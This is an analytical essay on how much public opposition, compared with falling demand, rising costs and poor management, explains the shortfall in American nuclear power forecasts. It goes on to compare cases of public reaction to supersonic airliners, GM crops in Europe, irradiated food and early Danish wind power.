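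Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on a range of qualities and found that two factors accounted for most of the answers. One was dread, which was high if a hazard seemed uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and unfairly distributed. The other was how unknown the hazard seemed, which was high if it was new, invisible and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored very high on both. Dread was the better predictor of how strictly people wanted the government to regulate a hazard. The early samples were small, with 40 League members, 30 students and 15 experts. The lay participants also came from around Eugene, Oregon, where voters had narrowly approved a four-year moratorium on the city's own nuclear plans in 1970. Later surveys in other places also found high dread of nuclear power.

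*The Social Amplification of Risk*, published in 1988 by Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Slovic and others, proposed a theory of how such fears spread. Journalists, scientists, agencies and campaigners pass on signals about an event, such as news reports and official statements, and can strengthen or weaken the message by choosing what to emphasise. The public then responds by moving away, protesting or voting. The effects of these responses, including new regulations and lost investment, can reach plants and even industries that had nothing to do with the event. Three Mile Island is the standard example, because the accident injured nobody but imposed costs on every reactor in the country.

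Experts were confused too during the accident at Three Mile Island. Federal officials spent a weekend worrying about a hydrogen explosion inside the reactor, which was impossible because there was not enough oxygen. The word "amplification" therefore fits poorly here, since it suggests that others exaggerated a correct signal, presumably the experts'. People who had heard contradictory statements from the authorities had some reason to trust none of them, and the AEC's earlier secrecy about core cooling had given them another.

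President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It concluded that the NRC, the AEC's successor as regulator, had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. The NRC issued no new operating licences for nearly a year and ordered changes to plants across the country. In 1980 it began requiring emergency plans for everyone within about ten miles of a reactor. It expected state and local governments to help prepare the plans, which let them obstruct a plant by refusing.

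Suffolk County, New York, refused in 1983 to approve an emergency plan for the Shoreham plant, on the grounds that nobody could evacuate Long Island safely. The plant was almost finished, but it ran only low-power tests, and its owner agreed in 1989 to close it after spending about $5.5 billion. Massachusetts, part of which lay within ten miles of the Seabrook plant, also refused to approve a plan. The utility had finished one of Seabrook's two reactors in 1986 and cancelled the other. The NRC changed its rules so that a company could write the emergency plan itself, and in 1990 it allowed the finished reactor to start.

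## Did opposition cause the shortfall, or did cost and falling demand?

Even a long list of plants that opponents stopped would account for little of the American shortfall. The forecast of 1,200 GW for 2000 was 1,102 GW too high, and the Shoreham plant would have supplied about 0.8 GW. Utilities ordered only 246 GW of reactors, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, part of a 1984 study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress. So utilities never ordered 954 GW of the gap, or 87%. They ordered the other 148 GW but cancelled the reactors or closed them before 2000.

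If opposition was the main cause, it must have worked mostly by discouraging orders for reactors. The rival explanations are that the country did not need the electricity and that reactors cost too much.

### Falling demand

Between 1960 and 1972, American electricity use grew by 7.1% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. From 1973 to 1982 it grew by 2.6% a year, a rate at which doubling takes 27 years. Most utilities had planned by extending the old trend, without considering economic growth or the price of electricity. The OTA reports that in 1972 utilities overestimated what they would build in the late 1970s by 25%, and in the early 1980s by 60%.

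Utilities still built more than they needed. Capacity grew by almost half between 1973 and 1982, and the reserve margin, the capacity left over at peak demand, rose from 21% to 33%. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20%. With that much spare capacity, they had little reason to order new power stations of any kind.

Forecasters also overestimated total energy use. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares old forecasts of American energy use in 2000 with the actual figure, 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo was 201 exajoules, which one of the forecasters cut to 172 in 1975. A 1979 forecast by two prominent economists was 168, even though they had assumed roughly the right prices for oil and electricity. They had underestimated how much more efficient the economy's energy use could become.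 No mass movement was blocking energy use as a whole, so forecasts could be this far too high without one.

But environmentalists had some influence on demand. In the 1970s California's energy commission concluded that growth in demand would slow, partly because nearly every home in the hot Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. The state then set efficiency standards, and Craig and colleagues credit this work with lowering demand and leading utilities to cancel planned power stations. Craig was affiliated with the Sierra Club, which had campaigned against "energy over-use". Nationally, the oil shocks, slower economic growth and higher electricity prices probably mattered more. The real price of electricity rose by about 4% a year from 1970 to 1982, after falling for two decades.

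Slow demand also doesn't explain why utilities cancelled more reactors than coal plants. It should have hurt both equally, but between 1972 and 1983 utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units, over twice the number of coal units they cancelled. In 1982 they planned to finish 43 GW of coal plants between 1988 and 1991, but only 11 GW of nuclear plants.

### Rising costs

The OTA considered cost the biggest reason for this difference. After allowing for inflation, reactors due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971, while the cost of coal plants roughly tripled. By 1984, a typical new reactor would probably produce more expensive electricity over its lifetime than a typical coal plant. Utilities were also in a poor position to borrow. Almost 80% of them had one of the two highest credit ratings in 1970, but fewer than a quarter did in the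 early 1980s.

These figures do not show why costs rose, and protest could have been one of the reasons. The technology itself is probably the cause if costs rise in every country that builds reactors, but if they rose only in the United States, the cause is more likely to be American, such as the country's regulators, courts or badly organised industry.

Early research concentrated on the United States and France. Koomey and Hultman (2007) studied 99 American reactors in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants*. A busbar cost is the full cost of electricity as it leaves the plant, including construction, fuel and operation. Construction costs rose both before and after Three Mile Island.

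Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, widened the comparison to 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. The Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, calls the United States an outlier in its summary of the paper. Costs rose much more slowly in several other countries and fell steadily in South Korea, where one company designs, builds and runs the plants. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus conclude that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

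Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected this conclusion. South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had fallen in the modern era, and its figures came from the national utility, without an independent audit. Koomey and colleagues calculated that the French figures left out €33 billion of the true €106 billion total. They also objected to the use of overnight costs, which are what a plant would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. In *Apples and oranges* (2017), Lovering and colleagues replied that their critics had confused trends in actual costs with the difference between estimates and final costs.

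Opponents did much of their damage by making utilities pay interest for longer. Studies of overnight costs exclude interest, so they miss this effect of protest. Both sides' evidence fits a middle position on what caused the shortfall. Costs rose in most countries from the 1970s on, so they could rise without American courts or an accident like Three Mile Island, but they rose unusually fast in the United States.

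### Regulation, management and design

Engineers normally expect a technology to become cheaper with practice. They measure this with a learning rate, L, the fraction by which the cost falls each time the total capacity ever built doubles:

cost after k doublings = initial cost × (1 − L)^k

Forecasts of reactor costs usually assume a learning rate between 1% and 10%, meaning that costs fall by that much each time cumulative construction doubles. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimated a rate of −115% for 107 American plants, which means that costs rose by 115% with each doubling. At that rate, three doublings multiply the cost by about ten. Repeating a design did not help, since the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard designs examined.

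They then broke down the costs of one common design between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase. The government database behind the estimate lists new safety rules as a cause, along with designs that kept changing, work that crews had to redo, and poor morale. Many of these problems overlap. A new rule costs far more if it arrives halfway through construction, and some companies had started building with as little as 10% of the design complete. Jessika Trancik, who worked on the research, told MIT News that the building process lacked "resilience" to changing conditions, whether these came from regulators or from the site.

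For the containment building, Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the increase from 1976 to 2017 came from safety inspectors and similar staff interrupting the work. They attributed about another 30% to changes in design and engineering practice, which had several purposes, including safety, and the remaining 40% or so to declining performance on site. In a survey of workers at six plants, craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management. They often lacked materials or tools, or had to wait for another crew.

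The 30% figure comes closest to measuring what safety regulation cost, but it is weak evidence about the decade when orders collapsed. The containment building made up only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost, and 80% of the increase came after 1987, when utilities had ordered nothing for years. Assigning each change to a cause also required judgment.

Differences between plants are better evidence of poor management. In 1983 Shoreham was expected to cost about $3,500 per kilowatt before interest, while Duke Power's McGuire plant in North Carolina cost $840, although the same federal agency regulated both companies. An analysis cited by the OTA found that costs were 8 to 10% lower for each site where the utility had already built a nuclear plant. Costs were 30 to 40% higher in the Northeast, which the OTA attributed mainly to wages and short building seasons.

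Local politics may have mattered as well. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states and finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants do not. It presents this as suggestive evidence that local opposition made reactors more expensive. The finding is a correlation, but the comparison with coal makes it more informative than a study of reactors alone, because factors such as high wages and cold winters should raise the cost of both kinds of plant.

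When regulation raised costs, public pressure was not always the reason. In 1975 a worker using a candle to check for air leaks set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, disabling much of its safety equipment. Regulators would have tightened the fire rules after that even without protests against nuclear power. Protest may have made the rules stricter or brought them sooner, but the cost data do not show by how much.

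### When did orders collapse?

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year. They ordered 13 from 1975 to 1978 and then none for the rest of the century. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident at Three Mile Island. By early 1979, before the accident, the government had also cut its forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 to 340 GW. The cut was equal to 78% of the eventual shortfall.

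The Breakthrough Institute argues in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that the accident sharply raised the cost of unfinished plants and that the country stopped building reactors as a result. Koomey and his co-authors agree that the accident raised costs. But orders began to collapse five years before the accident, so it cannot have caused the collapse and at most prevented a recovery.

A recovery was unlikely anyway. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, Koomey and Hultman point out that reserve margins stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984 and that interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. A 1978 law had also opened the electricity market to independent companies, whose investors had to bear the risk of cost overruns that utilities had been able to pass on to customers. Koomey and Hultman conclude that these and other causes together mattered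 more than the accident, though they doubt anyone will ever know exactly how much each contributed.

Timing is weaker evidence against the protest movement as a cause, because the movement began several years before the accident. Utilities placed a record number of orders in 1973, after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and during the core cooling hearings, so opposition was evidently not yet deterring many of them. Orders collapsed soon after the oil embargo, when demand slowed. But utilities may have needed a few years to discover how much opposition would cost them. They were learning this as construction times lengthened, at about the same time as they noticed the fall in demand.

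### France, Austria and the openness of governments

In France, opponents had much less effect. Tens of thousands marched on the site of a breeder reactor at Creys-Malville in 1977, and one protester died, but construction continued. The government did cancel a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany in 1981, but the state utility, EDF, had not yet ordered it, and EDF never abandoned a reactor it had ordered.

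French planners still forecast far too much nuclear power. *Nuclear Power: the great illusion*, from Global Chance, a French group critical of the programme, traces the forecasts of the official commission that advised on it. In 1973 the commission expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, 75% more than the 430 it actually used. By 1979 the commission had lowered its forecast to between 530 and 700. In its last reports it still planned for 158 GW of reactors by 2000, about 40 GW of them breeders. France built 64 GW of ordinary reactors, which was still more than it needed.

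The French plan was about 2.5 times too high, while the American forecast made in 1979 was 3.5 times too high. France had ineffective opposition, a single state utility and few alternatives to nuclear power, yet it missed its target by almost as large a factor as the United States did. Most of the error in forecasts from that period must have had causes other than opposition.

Austria is the clearest case of a public stopping a reactor. In November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up Zwentendorf, a finished plant of about 0.7 GW on the Danube. The no side won with 50.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes, and parliament then banned nuclear power. The construction money had already been spent, so high building costs cannot explain the decision. Some voters had other motives, though. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if the plant lost, which gave supporters of the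 opposition parties a reason to vote no regardless of their views on nuclear power.

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt offered a general explanation for such differences in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). He compared anti-nuclear movements in four democracies by how open the political system was to new demands and how able the government was to carry out its policies. Protesters in open systems could work through hearings, lawsuits and elections, while those in closed systems were pushed towards confrontation. A strong government could carry out its programme or deliberately change it, but a weak one could end up unable to do either.

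| | Government strong at carrying out policy | Government weak at carrying out policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to new demands** | Sweden: protest changed policy | United States: delay and stalemate |
| **Closed to new demands** | France: protest changed little | West Germany: confrontation and stalemate |

Kitschelt's scheme helps explain why a large movement accomplished little in France and why American opponents could delay plants without winning a vote in Congress. But each of the four combinations contains only one country, so any other peculiarity of that country could explain the result equally well. For example, France had one utility and a few standard designs, whereas dozens of American companies ordered reactors that differed from plant to plant. This difference would have made French reactors cheaper and quicker to build under any political system.

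### Chernobyl as a natural experiment

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread fallout across Europe. For other countries the accident was a shock unrelated to their own electricity demand or building costs. Economists call such an event a natural experiment, because they can use it to separate the effect of public fear from other causes.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary draft, used data on 34 countries to estimate the change in the growth of nuclear power after the accident:

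reactors added = β × after + country effect + controls

The left side is a country's net gain in operating reactors in a given year. "After" is 0 before Chernobyl and 1 afterwards, and the country effect allows for lasting differences between countries. β is the average change in this gain after the accident, in reactors per country per year.

| Countries | No further controls | Allowing for income per person | Allowing for each country's own trend |
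|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 others | 0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

All these estimates except the 0.01 are statistically significant at the 5% level. The fall was much larger in democracies, which had each been adding about one reactor a year. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier abstract (Qian, 2023), attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies and reports that it was greater in countries with large fossil fuel reserves.

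The main weakness is that Chernobyl happened to every country at once, so these estimates have no unaffected group and can only compare the years before and after 1986. They would also capture anything else that changed around then, such as the collapse in oil prices that year. The choice of outcome makes this worse, because a reactor enters the data when it starts operating, often ten years after it was ordered. The United States and France had 133 of the 294 reactors in democracies in 1985. American utilities had ordered none since 1978, and French orders had nearly stopped by 1985. Reactor growth in both countries was about to end with or without Chernobyl, so the estimates probably exaggerate the accident's effect.

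The draft's evidence on politics has better comparison groups. In Britain, Labour members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions increased their anti-nuclear speeches after Chernobyl by 0.13 a month relative to other members. The average for all members was 0.02 a month. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. In the United States, donations from fossil fuel companies became associated with votes against nuclear power in Congress only after the accident. The companies may have started giving to politicians who were already changing their minds. Still, the results suggest that part of what looked like a public reaction came from industries that competed with nuclear power.

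A Swedish study has a cleaner design because rain brought down much more of Chernobyl's fallout in some municipalities than in others, largely by chance. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) found that the more contaminated municipalities were more likely to vote for the anti-nuclear Green Party, after allowing for their earlier views on nuclear power. This is good evidence that the accident changed votes, but it does not measure how many reactors those votes prevented.

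### A rough division of the American gap

In 2000 the United States had about 810 GW of power stations of every kind, 390 GW less than the forecast of 1,200 GW for reactors alone. Even if every power station in the country had been nuclear, 35% of the shortfall would have remained.

A more realistic limit uses the 60% share that Goodman and Krymm expected reactors to reach. Sixty percent of 810 GW is 486 GW, which is still a generous estimate for nuclear power because it about equals the country's total growth in capacity from 1969 to 2000. On this assumption, low demand explains 714 GW of the gap, or 65%. Cost, finance, management, rival fuels and opposition can together explain at most the other 388 GW, or 35%.

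These percentages depend on counting the effect of demand first. If 1,200 GW was to be 60% of capacity, the forecast implied a total of 2,000 GW. If demand had grown that much but reactors had kept their actual share of 12%, the country would have had 242 GW of nuclear capacity, and low demand would explain only 144 GW of the gap, or 13%. But to judge the effect of the protests, we need to ask what would have happened without them if everything else, including demand, had stayed the same. The limit of 388 GW is therefore the right one, except to the extent that environmentalists themselves reduced demand.

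No study divides the 388 GW shortfall among its causes, and the causes affected each other. Opposition delayed plants, delay raised their cost, and expensive plants raised electricity prices, which reduced demand. Low demand then led some utilities to slow construction deliberately, which raised costs again. The records show which reactors utilities cancelled, but not which ones they never proposed because they feared opposition.

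Applying the 30% estimate for safety inspections to the whole 388 GW gives 116 GW, or 11% of the gap. This could be too high, because much safety regulation had nothing to do with protest, or too low, because it omits licensing delays, state moratoria and plants that nobody proposed. A reasonable guess is that opposition explains 5% to 20% of the gap, or about 55 to 220 GW.

Even the low end of that range would have increased the country's 98 GW of reactors by more than half, so opposition probably did limit how much capacity was built. But foreseeing that opposition would not have made the forecast accurate. If opposition reduced capacity to 98 GW from somewhere between 153 and 318 GW, it eliminated 36 to 69% of the capacity the country would otherwise have had. A forecaster in 1972 who foresaw only that reduction would have lowered the 1,200 GW forecast to between 370 and 770 GW, which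 was still about four to eight times too high.

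## Which other technologies met reactions that their forecasters left out?

Nuclear power may be a special case, because no other industry began with the atomic bomb. But the public also reacted strongly to supersonic airliners, genetically modified crops and irradiated food, and the campaign against reactors helped wind and solar power grow. Many other contested technologies spread despite opposition. These four cases are famous partly because the reaction mattered, so they can show how such reactions work, but not how common they are.

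### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s most of the aviation industry expected supersonic transports (SSTs), airliners that fly faster than sound, to replace ordinary jets, as jets had replaced propeller planes. According to FlightGlobal, forecasts at a 1967 airline conference put the market at 1,250 SSTs between 1972 and 1978. The British Aircraft Corporation, which was developing Concorde with a French partner, expected to sell at least 250. Boeing was designing a larger American SST with federal money. *The Supersonic Transport* (Chatham and Huddle, 1971), a study for Congress, gives three forecasts of the American SST's sales by 1990: 500 from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 515 from Boeing and 805 from the consultants Charles River Associates.

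An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. The boom reaches a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic route. Engineers measure its strength as overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure, in pounds per square foot.

The American government forecast the public's reaction to sonic booms before it had a design for a supersonic airliner. In "The Supersonic Transport", a chapter of *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel describe the proposal that President Kennedy sent to Congress in 1963. Its drafters thought the public would accept a boom of 1 pound per square foot. They expected "some scattered public reaction" at 1.5 pounds, a probable reaction at 2, especially at night, and a significant one at 2.5. Kennedy named three dangers that could justify ending the project: technical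 failure, poor economics, and "undue public disturbance" from booms.

The FAA tested the public's tolerance of sonic booms in 1964. From February to July, jets made 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City, about eight a day and none at night. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports the results of three rounds of interviews with almost 3,000 residents.

| Period | Average boom under the flight path (pounds per square foot) | Seriously annoyed | Could accept eight booms a day |
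|---|---|---|---|
| February to April | 1.13 | 37% | Over 90% |
| April to June | 1.23 | 44% | 81% |
| June to July | 1.60 | 56% | 73% |

Because the booms grew stronger during the test, the results cannot show whether people would have got used to booms of constant strength. Residents' beliefs made a large difference to whether they could accept the booms. By the end, 92% of those who thought that the SST was essential, that local booms were necessary and that they did no damage could accept them, compared with 57% of those who believed the opposite.

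Borsky's conclusion that the overwhelming majority could learn to live with the booms was a fair summary. But a coast-to-coast airline route 2,500 miles long, with a boom strip 50 miles wide, would have affected about eight million Americans at the country's average population density in 1970. If 27% of them could not accept the noise, that one route would have had more than two million opponents.

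Boeing's design then became louder. Its first version, with wings that swung back in flight, was too heavy, and the FAA chose a bigger aircraft over a less profitable one. The expected boom rose to 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration, above any level described as tolerable in the 1963 proposal. The project's director, General Jewell Maxwell, still predicted in 1968 that "people will come to accept the sonic boom".

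By then, William Shurcliff, a physicist in the Boston area, had organised the opposition. He and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967. Shurcliff ran it in the evenings, mailing newsletters to about 4,000 members with an addressing machine he had built himself. He also drew maps of the "bang zones" that regular flights would create, and newspapers reprinted them widely. David Brower's group, Friends of the Earth, helped publish Shurcliff's handbook, which sold more than 100,000 copies.

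Opponents had a chance to stop the project because it depended on public money, which Congress had to approve. In 1970 the House of Representatives approved the funds by only 176 to 172, and in December the Senate rejected them by 52 to 41. Both houses ended the project in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) traces the ban to opinion surveys about noise.

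Noise made the supersonic transport a national issue, but Primack and von Hippel judge that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. Fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, had opposed the project on economic grounds.

Fuel was a large part of the economic problem. Laurence Moss, an engineer who testified against the project, calculated that the Boeing SST would burn 0.33 pounds of fuel per seat-mile, about twice as much as a Boeing 747. The difference mattered little in 1970, when jet fuel cost about 11 cents a gallon. Chatham and Huddle reprint government estimates that the SST would cost 2.42 cents per seat-mile to operate on a 2,644-mile flight, 4% more than the 747's 2.33 cents. By 1980 the price of jet fuel had almost quadrupled after adjusting for inflation. At that fuel price, with everything else the same,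 the SST would cost about 3.9 cents per seat-mile and the 747 about 3.1, a difference of about 27%.

Concorde gives a rough idea of what might have happened if Congress had kept funding the American supersonic airliner. The British and French governments kept funding Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, all with the two national airlines. In January 1973, nine months before the oil embargo, Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concordes. Pan Am cited the aircraft's short range, small payload and high operating costs.

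The ban on overland flight closed some routes to Concorde, but it may explain little of the error in the American forecasts. Chatham and Huddle state that all the studies they cite already assumed no sonic booms over populated areas, but Primack and von Hippel write that the FAA based many of its market assessments on supersonic flight over land. The two accounts may refer to different studies. If Chatham and Huddle are right about the forecast of 500 sales, the FAA had allowed for the public's objection to booms and still overestimated sales, because it was wrong about costs. Protest probably ended the American project in 1971, but Boeing would probably have sold few of the aircraft anyway.

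Later forecasters stated their conditions openly. In about 1980, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* forecast sales of about 400 for a new supersonic transport by 2010, provided that it was economically viable and environmentally acceptable, but nobody built one.

The American ban is now ending, at least for quiet aircraft. In June 2025 President Trump's order *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (White House, 2025) gave the FAA 180 days to repeal it. The FAA published its proposal on 30 June 2026, almost seven months late. Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* that the proposal would replace the ban with an overpressure limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot, with further standards due by mid-2027. That limit is about a ninth of what Kennedy's advisers thought the public would accept, so the proposal would still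 outlaw the booms that people objected to in the 1960s.

NASA plans to fly its X-59 over American communities and survey the residents, much as the FAA did in Oklahoma City. The X-59 is an experimental aircraft whose shape should reduce the sonic boom to a thump. It reached Mach 1.4 (1.4 times the speed of sound) at 55,000 feet in June, according to *NASA X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions* (Ryan, 2026). It had made more than 40 flights by the end of October, according to *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (AIN, 2026).

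### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted, usually to let the plant survive a weedkiller or make its own insecticide. In the early 1990s seed and chemical companies expected to sell them on both sides of the Atlantic. The European Community had adopted an approval procedure in 1990. In 1996 two British supermarket chains introduced a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well.

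The best-known numerical forecasts were global. In the late 1990s Clive James, the founder of ISAAA, a group that promotes GM crops, projected that annual sales would reach at least $20 billion in 2010. ISAAA later put the actual figure at about $11 billion.

Opposition grew quickly after two events in 1996. In March, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, British ministers announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". That autumn, the first American shipments of GM soya reached Europe, where Greenpeace activists met the ships. BSE had nothing to do with GM soya, but it had given Europeans new reasons to distrust officials who vouched for food. The GM soya was also mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it as they could the tomato purée.

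Opponents of GM food acted through shops and governments. In 1998 and 1999 British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and large food manufacturers followed. They lost little by doing so, since GM soya offered shoppers no benefit they would miss. The European Union (EU) needed the support of national governments to approve new GM crops, and it approved none between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 five countries, including France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain.

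The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's halt on approvals of genetically modified crops at the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay. Approvals had resumed by then, but member governments could still delay them or ban crops at home. In 2015 the EU gave its members an explicit right to refuse cultivation without showing that a crop was dangerous, and 17 countries used it for their whole territory.

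ISAAA counted about 168 million hectares of GM crops in the Americas in 2019, about 1,500 times as much as in the EU. Farmers in the EU planted about 112,000 hectares, all of it insect-resistant maize and nearly all in Spain.

This ratio exaggerates the effect of the opposition, because GM crops suit American farming better. Most of the world's GM area is soya, maize, cotton and rapeseed, and Europe grows little soya or cotton. If European farmers had switched completely to GM varieties of those four crops and of sugar beet, they would have planted less than 25 million hectares, about a seventh of the American total. Differences in farming therefore account for a factor of about 7, and the opposition for a factor of at most about 200. The opposition's true effect was smaller, since many farmers would not have switched anyway. Maize borers, the pests that the insect-resistant variety kills,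 are a serious problem only in some regions. In Spain, where borers are common and the government allowed insect-resistant maize, farmers planted it on about a third of their maize land.

The reaction also did not keep GM crops out of the food supply. The EU imports about 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, mostly GM, to feed animals. Its GM labelling rules do not cover meat, milk or eggs from those animals, so shoppers who want to avoid such products will not find a GM label on them.

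Some people in authority had seen the risk of public opposition. In its 1993 White Paper on growth and employment, the European Commission complained that hostility to biotechnology was stronger in Europe than in the United States or Japan. The 1995 book in which Bauer examined resistance to nuclear power also covered biotechnology, a year before the soya ships arrived. Monsanto, the American company that developed the GM soya, had asked for federal regulation in the 1980s, partly to reassure the public. In 1999 its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, admitted to a Greenpeace conference that the company had probably antagonised more people than it had persuaded.

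The EU is now relaxing its rules for gene editing, a newer technology that can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law on GM organisms covered gene editing, but in December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to exempt edited plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. Food from these plants will need no GM label, though the seed will. The exemption excludes plants with the traits that made GM crops successful in the Americas, which are tolerating weedkillers and making known insecticides. The rules for older GM crops remain in place.

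### Irradiated food

Food irradiation kills insects and microbes with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. A dose of about 0.1 kilogray (100 joules per kilogram) stops potatoes from sprouting. A few kilograys kill most of the bacteria that cause food poisoning, and doses above about 25 kilograys can sterilise meat, which then keeps for years without a refrigerator. A dose of 10 kilograys would warm the food by about 2.4°C if all the energy became heat. At the energies that regulators allow, the treatment does not make food measurably radioactive.

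In the 1950s, food irradiation was a leading example of the peaceful use of atomic energy. The US Army wanted fresh-tasting meat that soldiers could carry anywhere, and the AEC hoped to find a use for the radioactive by-products of its reactors. Enthusiasts imagined kitchens that needed no refrigerators, though they made fewer numerical predictions than the forecasters of nuclear power did.

The first obstacle to food irradiation was a 1958 act of Congress that required companies to prove new food additives were safe and classified radiation as an additive. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved irradiated bacon in 1963. It withdrew the approval in 1968 because it found serious faults in the animal studies, though no mass campaign had demanded the withdrawal.

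The evidence that irradiated food is safe later became much stronger. In 1980 experts convened by three United Nations agencies, including the World Health Organization, concluded that doses of up to 10 kilograys did not make any food toxic. A later group found no need for an upper limit on the dose. But in Australia dozens of cats became paralysed after eating pet food that had received very high doses, and the government stopped the irradiation of cat food in 2009. Nobody has found a similar illness in people who eat irradiated food.

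Organised opposition to food irradiation in the United States began in the 1980s, when the FDA started to approve it for more foods. The Department of Energy was promoting the use of caesium-137 from nuclear weapons production, so campaigners could present irradiation as a way to dispose of nuclear waste. Maine banned the sale of most irradiated food in 1987, and New York and New Jersey imposed moratoria in 1989. In 1988 a caesium capsule leaked at an irradiation plant in Georgia, which made the link to nuclear waste harder to dismiss.

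Labels limited the sale of irradiated food more than bans did. Since 1986 the FDA has required shops to mark irradiated food with a symbol and the words "treated with radiation" or "treated by irradiation". Food companies feared that shoppers would read this as a warning, and several promised campaigners that they would not use irradiation. As a result, most people never had the chance to buy or refuse irradiated food.

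When shops did offer irradiated food, it sometimes sold well. A grocer near Chicago who stocked irradiated strawberries in 1992 found that they outsold ordinary ones by at least ten to one, though the shop had explained the process to its customers and the berries kept longer. Thousands of American shops began selling irradiated minced beef after 2000, following outbreaks of food poisoning, but SureBeam, the main company treating it, went bankrupt in 2004. This evidence suggests that companies held back mostly because they expected the public to object, and they may have overestimated the hostility.

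In 2005 the world irradiated about 405,000 tonnes of food, according to a survey by Tamikazu Kume and colleagues. That is less than 0.02% of the weight of the cereal harvest alone. Nearly half was spices and dried vegetables, which need no irradiation label in the United States when they are ingredients in other food. The EU requires a label even for a pinch of irradiated spice, and it irradiates only a few thousand tonnes of food a year, much of it frogs' legs.

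Cheap alternatives explain the failure of food irradiation at least as well as fear does. Refrigerators and freezers spread through American homes in the same decades, and fumigants killed insects in grain and spices at little cost. Sterilised beef also tasted bad, and tasters compared its smell to wet dog. These problems held irradiation back in the 1950s and 1960s, before opponents organised. Protest and labelling mattered more from the 1980s on, when the remaining uses were practical and regulators had approved them.

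Army researchers studied whether people would accept irradiated food, but by acceptance they mainly meant liking the taste. They had panels rate the meals and volunteers eat them. A forecast based on such tests would have missed people who objected to irradiation before tasting the food.

Irradiation has since come into regular use in trade. Many countries restrict methyl bromide, a fumigant that damages the ozone layer, and irradiation can kill fruit flies without it. The United States accepts irradiated mangoes from India and guavas from Mexico, and in 2021 Australia and New Zealand approved the treatment for all fresh fruit and vegetables. Irradiated meat remains legal in the United States but is rare in supermarkets.

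### Wind and solar power

Opposition to one technology can speed up the development of its rivals. In Denmark and West Germany, people who opposed reactors had to explain where else the electricity would come from, and some of them set out to build other sources.

The Danish government's energy plan of 1976 included several reactors. Denmark's main anti-nuclear group, the OOA, had formed two years earlier, and scientists sympathetic to it published an alternative plan that relied on wind, solar power and energy savings. At Tvind, on the west coast, teachers and volunteers from a group of schools built a two-megawatt wind turbine, then the largest in the world, which began running in 1978. Smaller turbines, built by carpenters and blacksmiths and bought by cooperatives of neighbours, were more important commercially, and firms such as Vestas began producing them in factories.

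The Danish state subsidized these efforts and then secured a market for the electricity. From 1979 it paid 30% of the cost of a turbine. In 1984 the utilities agreed to buy wind power at a price tied to household electricity rates, and a 1992 law set that price at 85% of the retail rate. Parliament had dropped nuclear power from its plans in 1985. Wind now supplies more than half of Denmark's electricity.

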